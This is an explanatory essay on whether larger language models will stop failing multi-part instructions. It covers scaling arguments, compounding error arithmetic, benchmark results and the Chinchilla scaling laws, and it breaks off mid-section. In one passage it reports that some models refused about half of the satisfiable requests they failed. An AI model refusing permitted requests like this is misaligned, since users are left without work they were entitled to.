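# Will Scale Alone Fix Instruction-Following Failures in Language Models?

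## What the question asks

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take requests in ordinary language but sometimes fail to follow part of a request. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tests models with requests such as writing a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". An essay that reads well and meets every other requirement still fails if it contains the word "the", because that word has an "e" in it.

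That is an instruction-following failure, which is an output that breaks an explicit instruction that another output could have satisfied. The request contains four constraints, which are requirements that a program can check separately. The model met three, so its per-instruction pass rate is 75%. Its all-instruction pass rate is zero, because that measure gives credit only when every constraint is met.

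People disagree about what such failures mean. Some think the technology is young, and that bigger models trained on more text will stop making these mistakes. Others point out that a seven-year-old who has read very few books can draw a house, colour the door red and write her name underneath when told to. (She could not write the essay without an "e", so the comparison only works for simpler requests.) They conclude that a model that has processed more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and still fails at a simple request, must lack something that more text will not supply.

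### How developers build a language model

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. Communications of the ACM's *Data Quality May Be All You Need* describes a token as roughly a short word or a fragment of one. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model usually receives "the" as one symbol rather than three letters, which makes a ban on the letter "e" harder to follow than it looks.

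Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a "large" model is one with many of them. According to Communications of the ACM, parameter counts grew from 340 million in Google's BERT to more than a trillion about five years later, in models such as GPT-4. But parameter count alone has never determined how well a model performs. Google's DeepMind built Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and four times the training text, and Chinchilla was 7% more accurate.

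Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, developers show the model text, have it predict the next token, and adjust the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure marks instructions as something to obey. A model that has only been pretrained may continue "Write an essay about wind power" with a second essay question, because exam papers often list one question after another.

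Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and sometimes train it further on human feedback. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) summarises this method. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that a grader accepts.

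### The argument from past progress

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the optimistic case its best-known form in *My Bet* (2022). Laid out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Critics have repeatedly picked out simple tasks that the current model fails, as signs that it lacks real intelligence.
2. Within a year or two, a larger model of much the same design has done most of those tasks.
3. The failures that remain are of the same sort.
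4. So larger models will get rid of those too.

Alexander's evidence came from a list of prompts that GPT-2, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly, published in January 2020 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. When told that two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that learning from text with nothing built in had failed despite having every advantage. Alexander tried nine of the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. On six more prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave the newer version a score of four and a half.

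He also bet on the claim, this time with image generators. The wager used five prompts with several parts each, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. In June 2022 the best model got none of them right and tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The score was two out of five by January 2024 and five out of five by June 2025 (Alexander, 2025, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*).

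The record is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Marcus's lists contained only failures, so the next model could hardly have scored worse on them. By 2022 OpenAI had also begun training its GPT-3 models on instructions, so the improvement may not be due to size. Premise 3 is also a guess about failures that nobody has fixed yet. Alexander partly grants this, since he accepted that Marcus might be right about a missing ingredient and denied only that the published examples revealed it.

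*larger language models may disappoint you*, a 2021 essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, gives another argument for the same conclusion that does not rely on the track record, though its title suggests doubt about where the argument leads. Predicting text perfectly would require most of what people know, since the text includes textbooks on advanced mathematics and conversations between experts. A model that keeps getting better at prediction therefore has to keep acquiring skills. It is unclear whether any model that anyone could afford to train would learn the last and hardest patterns, which might include careful compliance with odd requests.

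### The argument from the child

The pessimistic case also fits in four lines:

1. A seven-year-old follows plain instructions with several parts after meeting a modest amount of language.
2. A language model has trained on trillions of words and still sometimes fails such instructions.
3. If data were all the model lacked, trillions of words would have supplied it.
4. So the model lacks something other than data.

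*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, makes the comparison with a younger child. It estimates that even an extremely talkative household produces only about 105 million words in four years. The psychologist Michael Frank gives a lower soft upper bound of about a million words a month in Frank (2023). *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, extends the count to adulthood and gives about 200 million tokens for a person, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model.

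Nobody seriously disputes a gap of that order. The argument is vulnerable at premise 3, because a model that learns slowly may still learn to follow instructions. The gap shows that children have some advantage that models lack, but not that a model needs it to become reliable. Premise 1 also needs care, because children fail to follow instructions too. A child sent upstairs for shoes and a coat may bring back only the shoes. The relevant comparison is how often a child and a model fail on the same request.

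Alexander's argument is about how reliable a model can become, while the child comparison is about how efficiently it learns. Both could be right, and Patel comes close to saying so. He observes that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before writing competent code would not be worth training, but a company can pay to train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If enough training makes a model reliable on every common instruction, its inefficient learning only makes training more expensive.

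The arguments do conflict over instructions that nobody thought to train on. A model that becomes reliable by learning one familiar case after another will be weak on the cases it hasn't covered, where its poor efficiency will again cause errors.

### What "scale alone" can mean

Scale alone, in the strict sense, means a larger pretraining run with more parameters, text and computation but the same training method. The claim that scale alone will fix instruction-following failures is bold only in this sense.

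Many people who say "scale" mean more training of every kind, including post-training. Patel argues that most recent progress has come this way, from more and better data, with reinforcement learning used to produce it. He points to the hundreds of experts whom data companies hire to write worked examples for a single skill. If instruction following improves because thousands of people wrote examples of it, the training data has grown, but anyone who predicted that raw size would be enough was wrong.

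A third meaning of "scale" is the amount of computation used to produce an answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they reply, and a user can also have a model draft several answers and keep the best. Both methods use more computation per answer without changing the model's parameters.

The different senses of "scale" do not always go together in practice. In a comparison of commercial models, *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 660 broken instructions for GPT-5 at its medium setting, the fewest of any model tested, against 812 for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o4-mini and 1,061 for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The paper credits GPT-5's training method and architecture rather than extra computation at answer time. A count of violations cannot establish that explanation, though it may be right. The large companies do not publish their training data, a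 practice criticized in Communications of the ACM, and an outsider cannot tell which of several simultaneous changes produced the lower count.

Sceptics are no more precise when they say that "scaling breaks down". *Leon Lang's Shortform* lists several meanings of the phrase. Prediction error may stop falling at the expected rate. It may keep falling while performance on actual tasks doesn't improve. Or task performance may improve too slowly to justify the cost. In the last case, a company could stop building bigger models even though each increase in size still helped a little.

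### What might be missing

"Something other than data" is just as elastic, and there are at least four candidates.

One possible cause of these failures is the training signal. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people would write, not for following instructions. If this is the only cause, the remedy is more and better post-training, which people who define "scale" broadly would count as a success for scale.

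A deeper gap would lie in the learning algorithm, the procedure that updates parameters from experience. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* grants that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all the data used to train a self-driving car, since the teenager also has 18 years of other experience. But the commenter says no known learning algorithm could take the equivalent of those 18 years from games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen conjectures that brains may work like enormously oversized networks that make very large adjustments while learning from a small, varied set of data. The idea is untested as a method for training machines.

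The fault might instead lie in the architecture, the fixed design of the network that processes the text. *The Instruction Gap* suggests that "fundamental architectural limitations" may explain the violations it counted. This does not fit well with its own finding that GPT-5 had half as many violations as the worst model tested, which had 1,330, because as far as outsiders know, both models share the same broad type of architecture.

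The last candidate is knowledge that children do not get from language. Some of it may be innate. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says humans are "intelligent from the start" and build upwards from simple competence. Some of it may come through the body. Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a research framework in which sight, sound, movement and touch all help a child understand words. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' account of the same framework, *Brains over Bots*, children's advantage comes from how they learn from what they receive, not from how much they receive. That sounds more like a point about the algorithm, so the candidates overlap.

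The difference matters because developers already know how to work on a poor training signal, but someone would have to discover a missing algorithm.

### Three ways to break an instruction

The stray "the" in the essay on renewable energy could have several causes, and the finished essay would look the same in each case. The model may lack information about which of its tokens contain an "e". It may have that information but have stopped applying the ban by the second paragraph. Or the ban may have had less influence on the output than the model's tendency to write normal English, in which "the" is the most common word.

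Failures of understanding best fit the argument from the child. *RoboFollow* (2026) tested models that steer robots from spoken-style commands and camera images, and their performance fell severely across three levels of generalization. The paper infers that the models treat instructions as "shallow task identifiers", meaning that the words trigger a practised routine without the model identifying which object or action they refer to.

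A model can also understand an instruction but lose track of it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) used more than 8,000 prompts to test whether three models followed formatting rules while working on another task. Compliance dropped by 2 to 21%, most for rules that apply at the end of a response. Making the rule more prominent in the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%. Since prominence doesn't explain what a rule means, the models must have already understood it. Vasileva's partial-credit scoring captures the same distinction. A 48-word answer to a request for 50 words fails the constraint but scores 0.96 for closeness, and a model with many such near misses understands the constraint but doesn't manage to keep to it.

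In failures of priority, the model puts something else ahead of the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* tests small models for these failures by giving them a familiar task with an instruction that conflicts with the task's usual goal, and separately measures whether they can do the task at all. Large models, including agents near the current frontier, can also complete a task correctly while breaking an instruction. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of recent AI agents that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this happened in 30.6% of failed attempts on tasks with added instructions. The designers had added those instructions to tasks that a reference model could already solve, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use.

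Researchers can get some idea of which fault occurred by reading the reasoning that reasoning models write out. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) sort failures by whether the model missed or misstated an instruction, ranked conflicting instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision but gave an answer that violated it. The proportions of these failures varied between models and changed as conversations grew longer.

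Without that kind of evidence, the two sides can explain the same failure differently. After winning his bet, Alexander asked for a harder picture, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven carrying a key, and the model got it wrong. He suspects that its difficulty is like that of a person trying to hold a long request in mind after hearing it once, but admits that he cannot prove it. Marcus thinks such failures show that the models lack the ability to build wholes out of parts.

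### What each view predicts

People who trust scale expect every kind of failure to keep becoming rarer as models grow, without levelling off. The best test is to compare models that were trained the same way and differ only in size. Falling error rates from one commercial release to the next are weaker evidence, because developers change more than size. A task on which larger models do worse (inverse scaling) would be evidence against the view. The argument from the child implies nothing about error rates unless its supporters also claim that the missing ingredient is necessary for reliability, not only for efficient learning. In that case, they should expect failures to level off at a rate that a careful person would consider too high, and to stay there until developers change the training method.

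Those who point to how children learn expect models to keep needing far more data than children do, however large the models get. Patel works from a published scaling law, a fitted formula for prediction error, and finds that even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold. Believers in scale can fairly reply that this gap is harmless, but they then give up any claim that size will close it. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a competition of the same name, in which researchers look to child development for better methods instead of building bigger models. If an ordinary model trained on only as much language as a child gets followed instructions as a child does, that would refute the claim that models need trillions of words. If only a redesigned model did so, the redesign would be a good clue to what had been missing.

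The two sides disagree most about unfamiliar instructions. If scale is enough, models should eventually follow new kinds of instruction as well as the kinds they were trained on. If the child has something the models lack, the gap should remain, and models should keep failing new tests even after they pass the old ones. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected that its prompts had been public for three years, long enough for developers to train on them. He asked the same model for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed four times in a row. Marcus predicts that counterexamples of this kind will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

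## How small error rates add up across many instructions

A request with many constraints gives a model many chances to fail, and one failure is enough to spoil the result. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, independently of the others. It then satisfies all k constraints with probability p^k. At p = 90%, a model meets all four constraints of a short request about two-thirds of the time. With twenty constraints, it succeeds about one time in eight.

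To follow all twenty instructions in 90% of requests, a model needs a per-instruction pass rate of about 99.5%, the twentieth root of 0.9. That is about one miss in 200 instructions, compared with one in ten for a model with a 90% per-instruction pass rate.

Chains of steps follow the same rule if one wrong step ruins the outcome. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest chain it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When errors are rare, this length is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a chain about ten times as long.

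| Pass rate per instruction | Meets all 5 | Meets all 20 | Meets all 100 | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

These calculations assume that failures are independent and that p stays the same as the number of constraints grows. Either assumption could be wrong. If a model always met either every constraint or none, it would satisfy all twenty as often as it satisfied any one. If extra constraints distracted the model, p would fall, and long requests would fail even more often than the table suggests.

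### Whether real models follow the rule

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested whether multiplying a model's pass rates on individual instructions predicts how often it will follow all of them. They attached between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks and had a program check the results. They then predicted how often six models would satisfy all ten instructions. When they multiplied the pass rates for each instruction given alone, the predictions were too high, with an average error of 34 percentage points. When they used the pass rates for each instruction given with nine others, the average error fell to 2 points.

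Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions works, but p, the rate for each instruction, falls as more are added, sometimes sharply. In a companion test on computer code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five more. One of the added rules required a licence notice in the file, and that text also had to fit the limit. The drop may therefore be due more to how particular rules interact than to how many there were.

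Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation tests requests with up to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types, and excludes combinations that no text could satisfy. Across 15 models and 369,753 checks, the average per-instruction pass rate fell gradually as constraints were added. The rate was about 72% with one constraint, and each extra constraint reduced it to 92.2% of its previous value, which gives the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) for k constraints. Vasileva fitted the formula to requests with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points.

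The all-instruction pass rate fell much faster. At eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 5.7% of requests. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fully satisfied at least half of its requests at six constraints and fewer than half at seven. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below half at three constraints or fewer.

Vasileva points out that five or six constraints is close to the number of items people can hold in mind at once, but doesn't claim a common mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. A threshold that comes from multiplying pass rates changes whenever those rates change, so it isn't a fixed capacity like a number of memory slots.

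Vasileva also measured whether failing one constraint made a model more likely to fail another. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always fail together, the average was 0.067. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule about sentence count and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a given word. Almost no pair of constraints was easier together than apart, so a user cannot offset the difficulty of a long request by choosing constraints that go well together.

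### Why 5.7% is so much more than 0.41^8

If a model had a 41% chance of satisfying each of eight constraints, and failures were independent, it would satisfy all eight about 0.08% of the time. The actual rate is about seventy times higher because the 41% is an average over models and requests that vary widely.

If one model passes 80% of constraints and another passes 2%, their average pass rate is 41%. The better model meets every constraint in about 17% of eight-constraint requests and the other in practically none, so their average completion rate is about 8%. Nearly all the successes come from the better model, but the average pass rate doesn't show how strong that model is.

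Vasileva's models differed almost as much. At eight constraints, their per-instruction rates ranged from 80% for GPT-5.5 to 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, which accounts for only part of the gap.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Models avoided a single forbidden word about 90% of the time but almost never produced an exact number of characters. A model is therefore far more likely to meet all the constraints in a request with eight easy ones than you would expect from the average.

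Some errors also make a whole response fail at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the requests they failed, although all of those requests could be satisfied. Other models left out the tags that marked where the answer began and ended, so the program scored their working as part of the answer. These failures lower the average pass rate but don't affect the model's other responses.

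Across requests of all sizes, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42% of constraints and fully satisfied 39% of requests. Llama 3.1 405B met slightly more constraints, 46%, but fully satisfied only 12% of requests. Gemini tended to meet either all of a request's constraints or almost none, while Llama's errors were spread across most of its responses.

This qualifies the claim that failures are nearly independent. Vasileva measured the links between constraints by taking the median across models, and a median hides a few models that fail in blocks. GPT-5.5 also did a little better than the rule predicts. With six constraints per request, it passed 86% of individual constraints. If failures were independent and all requests equally hard, it would have met every constraint in 40% of requests, but it did so in more than half.

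### Near misses

Partial credit helps show which constraints models struggle with most in long requests. Vasileva subtracts the rate of full passes from the average partial score and calls the difference the comprehension-maintenance gap. When told not to repeat any word, models earned 79% partial credit but complied fully only 28% of the time, a gap of about 50 points. The gap was 2 points when they were told to include certain words. Compliance also fell faster for constraints with wide gaps as requests grew.

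Wide gaps fit Vasileva's view that models understand such rules but fail to follow them, but partial credit can be easy to earn. Most words in a 50-word text are different anyway, so a model that ignored the rule against repeating words would still score well.

The explanation doesn't fit the ban on a letter well. This instruction has one of the widest gaps, at 49 points, but models followed it almost as well in long requests as in short ones. Of the violations, 71% came in the first fifth of the response. A model writing the essay on renewable energy is therefore more likely to use an "e" in its opening sentences than to avoid the letter for two paragraphs and then use it.

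### What planning and retries can do

If tries were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 83% of the time. Vasileva gave three models five tries at each request and counted a success if any try met every constraint. At best, this raised their success rates by 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent tries would have raised them by 51 to 54. The models wrote a different text each time but tended to fail the same requests again.

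That finding is consistent with constraints being nearly independent. Failing the word count does little to predict whether the model will also fail the letter ban in the same response, although failing once across five responses to the same request is a strong sign that it will fail again.

Having models check and revise their own answers helped about as much as retries, and both moved the threshold by only one or two constraints. Planning before writing didn't help, and GPT-5.5's threshold fell from eight constraints to seven when it planned. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more when Vasileva let it write a longer output, which raised its threshold from three constraints to five. The test therefore partly measured how much room the models had to write.

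### Seven constraints and two thousand keywords

Other researchers have reported far higher limits on how many instructions models can follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, and the weakest models quickly fell to between 7 and 15%.

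Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes the company's rerun of the test in May 2026. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems and promotes it in the same post. It reports that leading models start to drop words when lists reach about 2,000 words, up from some 200 to 300 a year earlier. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750.

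Arize repeated the original test on three of the 2025 models and got similar curves, which supports its rerun, though the results differed by about 10 percentage points at 500 words. The improvement is also too large to be noise, since the new models included all 500 words and Arize had to build a list of 10,000 to find where they failed. But Arize ran GPT-5.5 only 92 times, and it removed words that set off Claude's safety filter.

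GPT-5.5 thus handles 5,000 instructions on one test but fails most requests with seven on another, mainly because the tests are scored differently. IFScale measures the share of required words that a model includes, which is a per-instruction pass rate. At a 99% pass rate, a report with 5,000 required words omits about 50 of them and fails by Vasileva's standard. To have a 50% chance of including every word on a list of 2,000, a model would need a pass rate of about 99.97%.

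The instructions also differ in difficulty. A model meets a required-word instruction as soon as it uses the word in any suitable sentence, but a rule about the number of paragraphs and the sentences in each depends on the whole text. Vasileva's models met 80% of required-word constraints and 40% of those on paragraph structure. IFScale also repeats a single kind of instruction, so a model with a good method for including one word can use it for all of them.

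*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested prompts that gave 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules concerned things like length, the closing sentence and the number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80.

Those results correspond to average pass rates of about 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5% per rule. If the rate had stayed at 99.4%, Claude Sonnet 5 would have followed all 80 rules in about 60% of essays. Harada and colleagues found the same kind of decline, but here it occurs with more rules. Crowding may explain some of it, because every required word takes up space in a length-limited essay.

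The rise from 200 or 300 words to 2,000 shows that models got much better at one kind of instruction in a year of development. It doesn't show that they improved because they were bigger, since the companies behind the leading closed models don't disclose how large those models are and change more than size between releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved with a longer output limit and no change to the model.

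### Constraints on a section and on the whole text

A constraint's difficulty also depends on how much of the text it covers. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents from an outline, and most constraints applied to only one section each. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, while the sections around it had different rules. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these documents, with lists of up to 80 constraints.

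Goldstein and colleagues also tested models on tasks in which every constraint applied to the whole response. These tasks had about a tenth as many constraints, yet GPT-5.5's average score fell to 0.71, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.94 to 0.66, and Claude Fable 5's from 0.88 to 0.65. No model scored above 0.85. The scores are weighted averages that give credit for each constraint met, so the share of fully compliant documents would be lower.

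The high scores on the outlined documents make sense if a model can treat each section as a separate short request. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document barely affected the frontier models' work on a given section, though it steadily worsened that of the much weaker GPT-5 nano.

The low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5 nano also averaged 0.71 on the tasks with constraints on the whole response, level with GPT-5.5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is odd if those tasks measure skill at following instructions. Goldstein and colleagues did not check whether any task's constraints contradicted each other, so some of the low scores may reflect impossible tasks rather than failures to follow instructions.

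### Chains of steps

When each step builds on the last, an early mistake can do more damage than a stray word in an essay. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

Almost every model got the first turn right. Without written reasoning, larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but even for the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this part of the study, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

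The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. They marked each new turn only on whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100.

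Errors in the record of a model's earlier work make it more likely to err again, an effect called self-conditioning. Pretraining encourages this by rewarding a model for continuing text in the way it has been going. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long record well when it was correct but still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen reasoning models did not show the effect.

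Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the multiplication rule, GPT-5 makes one mistake in roughly 10,000 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so the difference between them would look negligible.

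On longer practical tasks, the rule is only a starting point. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes it as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The rule does not account for agents' ability to notice and repair mistakes. According to the survey, runs in practice tend either to go well or to derail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

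*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) applies the arithmetic to more recent models. On command-line tasks with six segments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Their pass rates over all six segments were 47% and 16%. The example shows how a modest difference grows, but it cannot test whether failures are independent. The paper's average is the geometric mean of the pass rates at successive segments, so raising it to the sixth power gives the overall result by definition.

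Strict marking also lowers scores sharply on long command-line tasks. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 such tasks, Grok 4.5 earned about half of the available credit on average but reached 95% of it on only 28% of tasks. When only full marks counted, most models scored zero. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which has 77 tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached the 95% mark on 48% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 42%. These tasks also require technical skill, so not every failure is a failure to follow instructions.

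The software around a model can change how quickly its score falls as sequences get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. When the same model worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, its score fell less than that of any other system in the comparison. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps when the model worked on its own, but declined more gradually inside Claude Code.

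Getting a model to attempt every step is easier than getting it to do each one correctly. In *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) had models answer up to 300 quiz questions in an order that jumped around the list. More structured prompts raised the share of steps the models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%.

### How a small error can look like a missing ability

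Suppose successive versions of a model follow 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.5% of instructions. The share of 100-instruction requests in which they follow every instruction rises from almost zero to 0.6%, then 37%, then 61%. Someone who tested only those long requests would think the third version had suddenly acquired an ability, even though the model had been improving steadily.

Alexander's bet on image generators may be an example of this. A picture failed if any part was wrong, so the jump from no successes to a full score could have come from slow, steady progress on each part.

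It is just as easy to underestimate a model. A model that follows 99% of instructions still fails 63% of requests that contain 100 of them, and a user who sees it fail that often may decide that it cannot follow instructions. Marcus's stage picture may be an example. If the picture had ten separate requirements and the model met each one 90% of the time, it would fail four times in a row about 18% of the time. Repeated attempts also tend to fail in the same way, which makes four straight failures more likely. Four failures are therefore weak evidence that the model cannot build wholes out of parts.

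Still, some low pass rates reflect a missing ability. In Vasileva's test, Grok 4.1 passed 55% of requests with a single constraint, but its results varied widely by constraint type. It scored close to zero on seven of the 36 types, including an exact number of characters, and close to 100% on seven others. A request that includes a constraint the model cannot follow will fail, however reliable the model is on the rest.

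Researchers can tell whether a model is unreliable or is missing something it needs by testing each kind of instruction alone, repeatedly. If the errors are scattered across kinds of instruction and go away on a second try, the model is unreliable, and a higher pass rate would fix the problem. If the same kind fails every time, the model lacks something specific, such as information about the letters inside its tokens. The three models that Vasileva gave five tries fall in between, since the extra tries produced only about two-fifths of the gain that would be possible if the errors were purely random.

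## What improves as models grow

Larger models predict text better, and they improve so regularly that a formula can forecast the gain. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known version to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a model that always assigned that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

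E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will write next. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text, D. A and B determine how large these two errors are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives:

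L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times Chinchilla's parameters and the same text, the middle term would fall to 0.038 and the loss to about 1.89. Chinchilla gives the correct token a probability of about 14.4% (geometric mean), and the model with ten times the parameters would give it 15.1%. Unlimited parameters and text would raise that to 18.5%. The formula also shows why Chinchilla could beat the larger Gopher. Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a loss of 1.99, because having less text raises its loss more than its larger size lowers it.

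The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the formula with its original constants fitted them badly. Rounding had distorted the constants, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 and predict almost the same benefit from ten times the parameters as the originals, about 0.045, but they leave only 0.16 of removable error in Chinchilla instead of 0.25. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts also get worse as models get further beyond those used to fit it.

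### From prediction error to obedience

The formula has no term for instruction following. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text shows someone carrying out an unusual request. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to a passage whose writer follows a rule such as avoiding the letter "e", and that mastering such rules would lower a model's loss on each of those tokens by one unit. The average loss would then fall by 0.00001. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the average by 4,500 times as much, but the formula does not show whether any of that improvement occurs on those passages.

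On this point, nostalgebraist disagrees with enthusiasts for scale. He argues that the abilities people care about might depend on the last tiny reduction in loss. Models could then improve at prediction through many tenfold increases in size without becoming noticeably more capable.

A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting when people won't follow instructions. People ignore questions on forums and overrun word limits, and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce those habits. As nostalgebraist points out, pretraining partly involves working out which mistakes a particular writer is likely to make.

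Evidence on whether ability improves as loss falls is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined results from 46 tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions and choosing the likeliest ending to a passage. Only 18 showed smooth improvement as loss fell. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be predictable. Small changes in method also affected the results. Scores on a common-sense quiz moved up and down in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details.

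*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more encouraging work in which loss tracked ability closely across model sizes and architectures, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Two models with equal loss on the same data would then be about equally capable. This helps researchers compare models, but it doesn't tell them how much ability improves with a given drop in loss, so they still have to measure directly how instruction following changes with size.

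### Telling a model to get the answer wrong

The clearest comparisons use models from one family, which share a design and a training method and differ mainly in their number of parameters. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave the models familiar tasks with instructions that required something other than the usual answer. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

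Farajidizaji and Raina also asked every question in the normal way. Their instruction-following failure rate counts only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked normally:

failure rate = questions with the correct answer under both instructions ÷ questions with the correct answer under the normal instruction

The restriction matters because a model that can only guess will often choose a wrong option, which would look like following the instruction. The table gives the lowest and highest failure rates among each task's three sets of questions, with each rate averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

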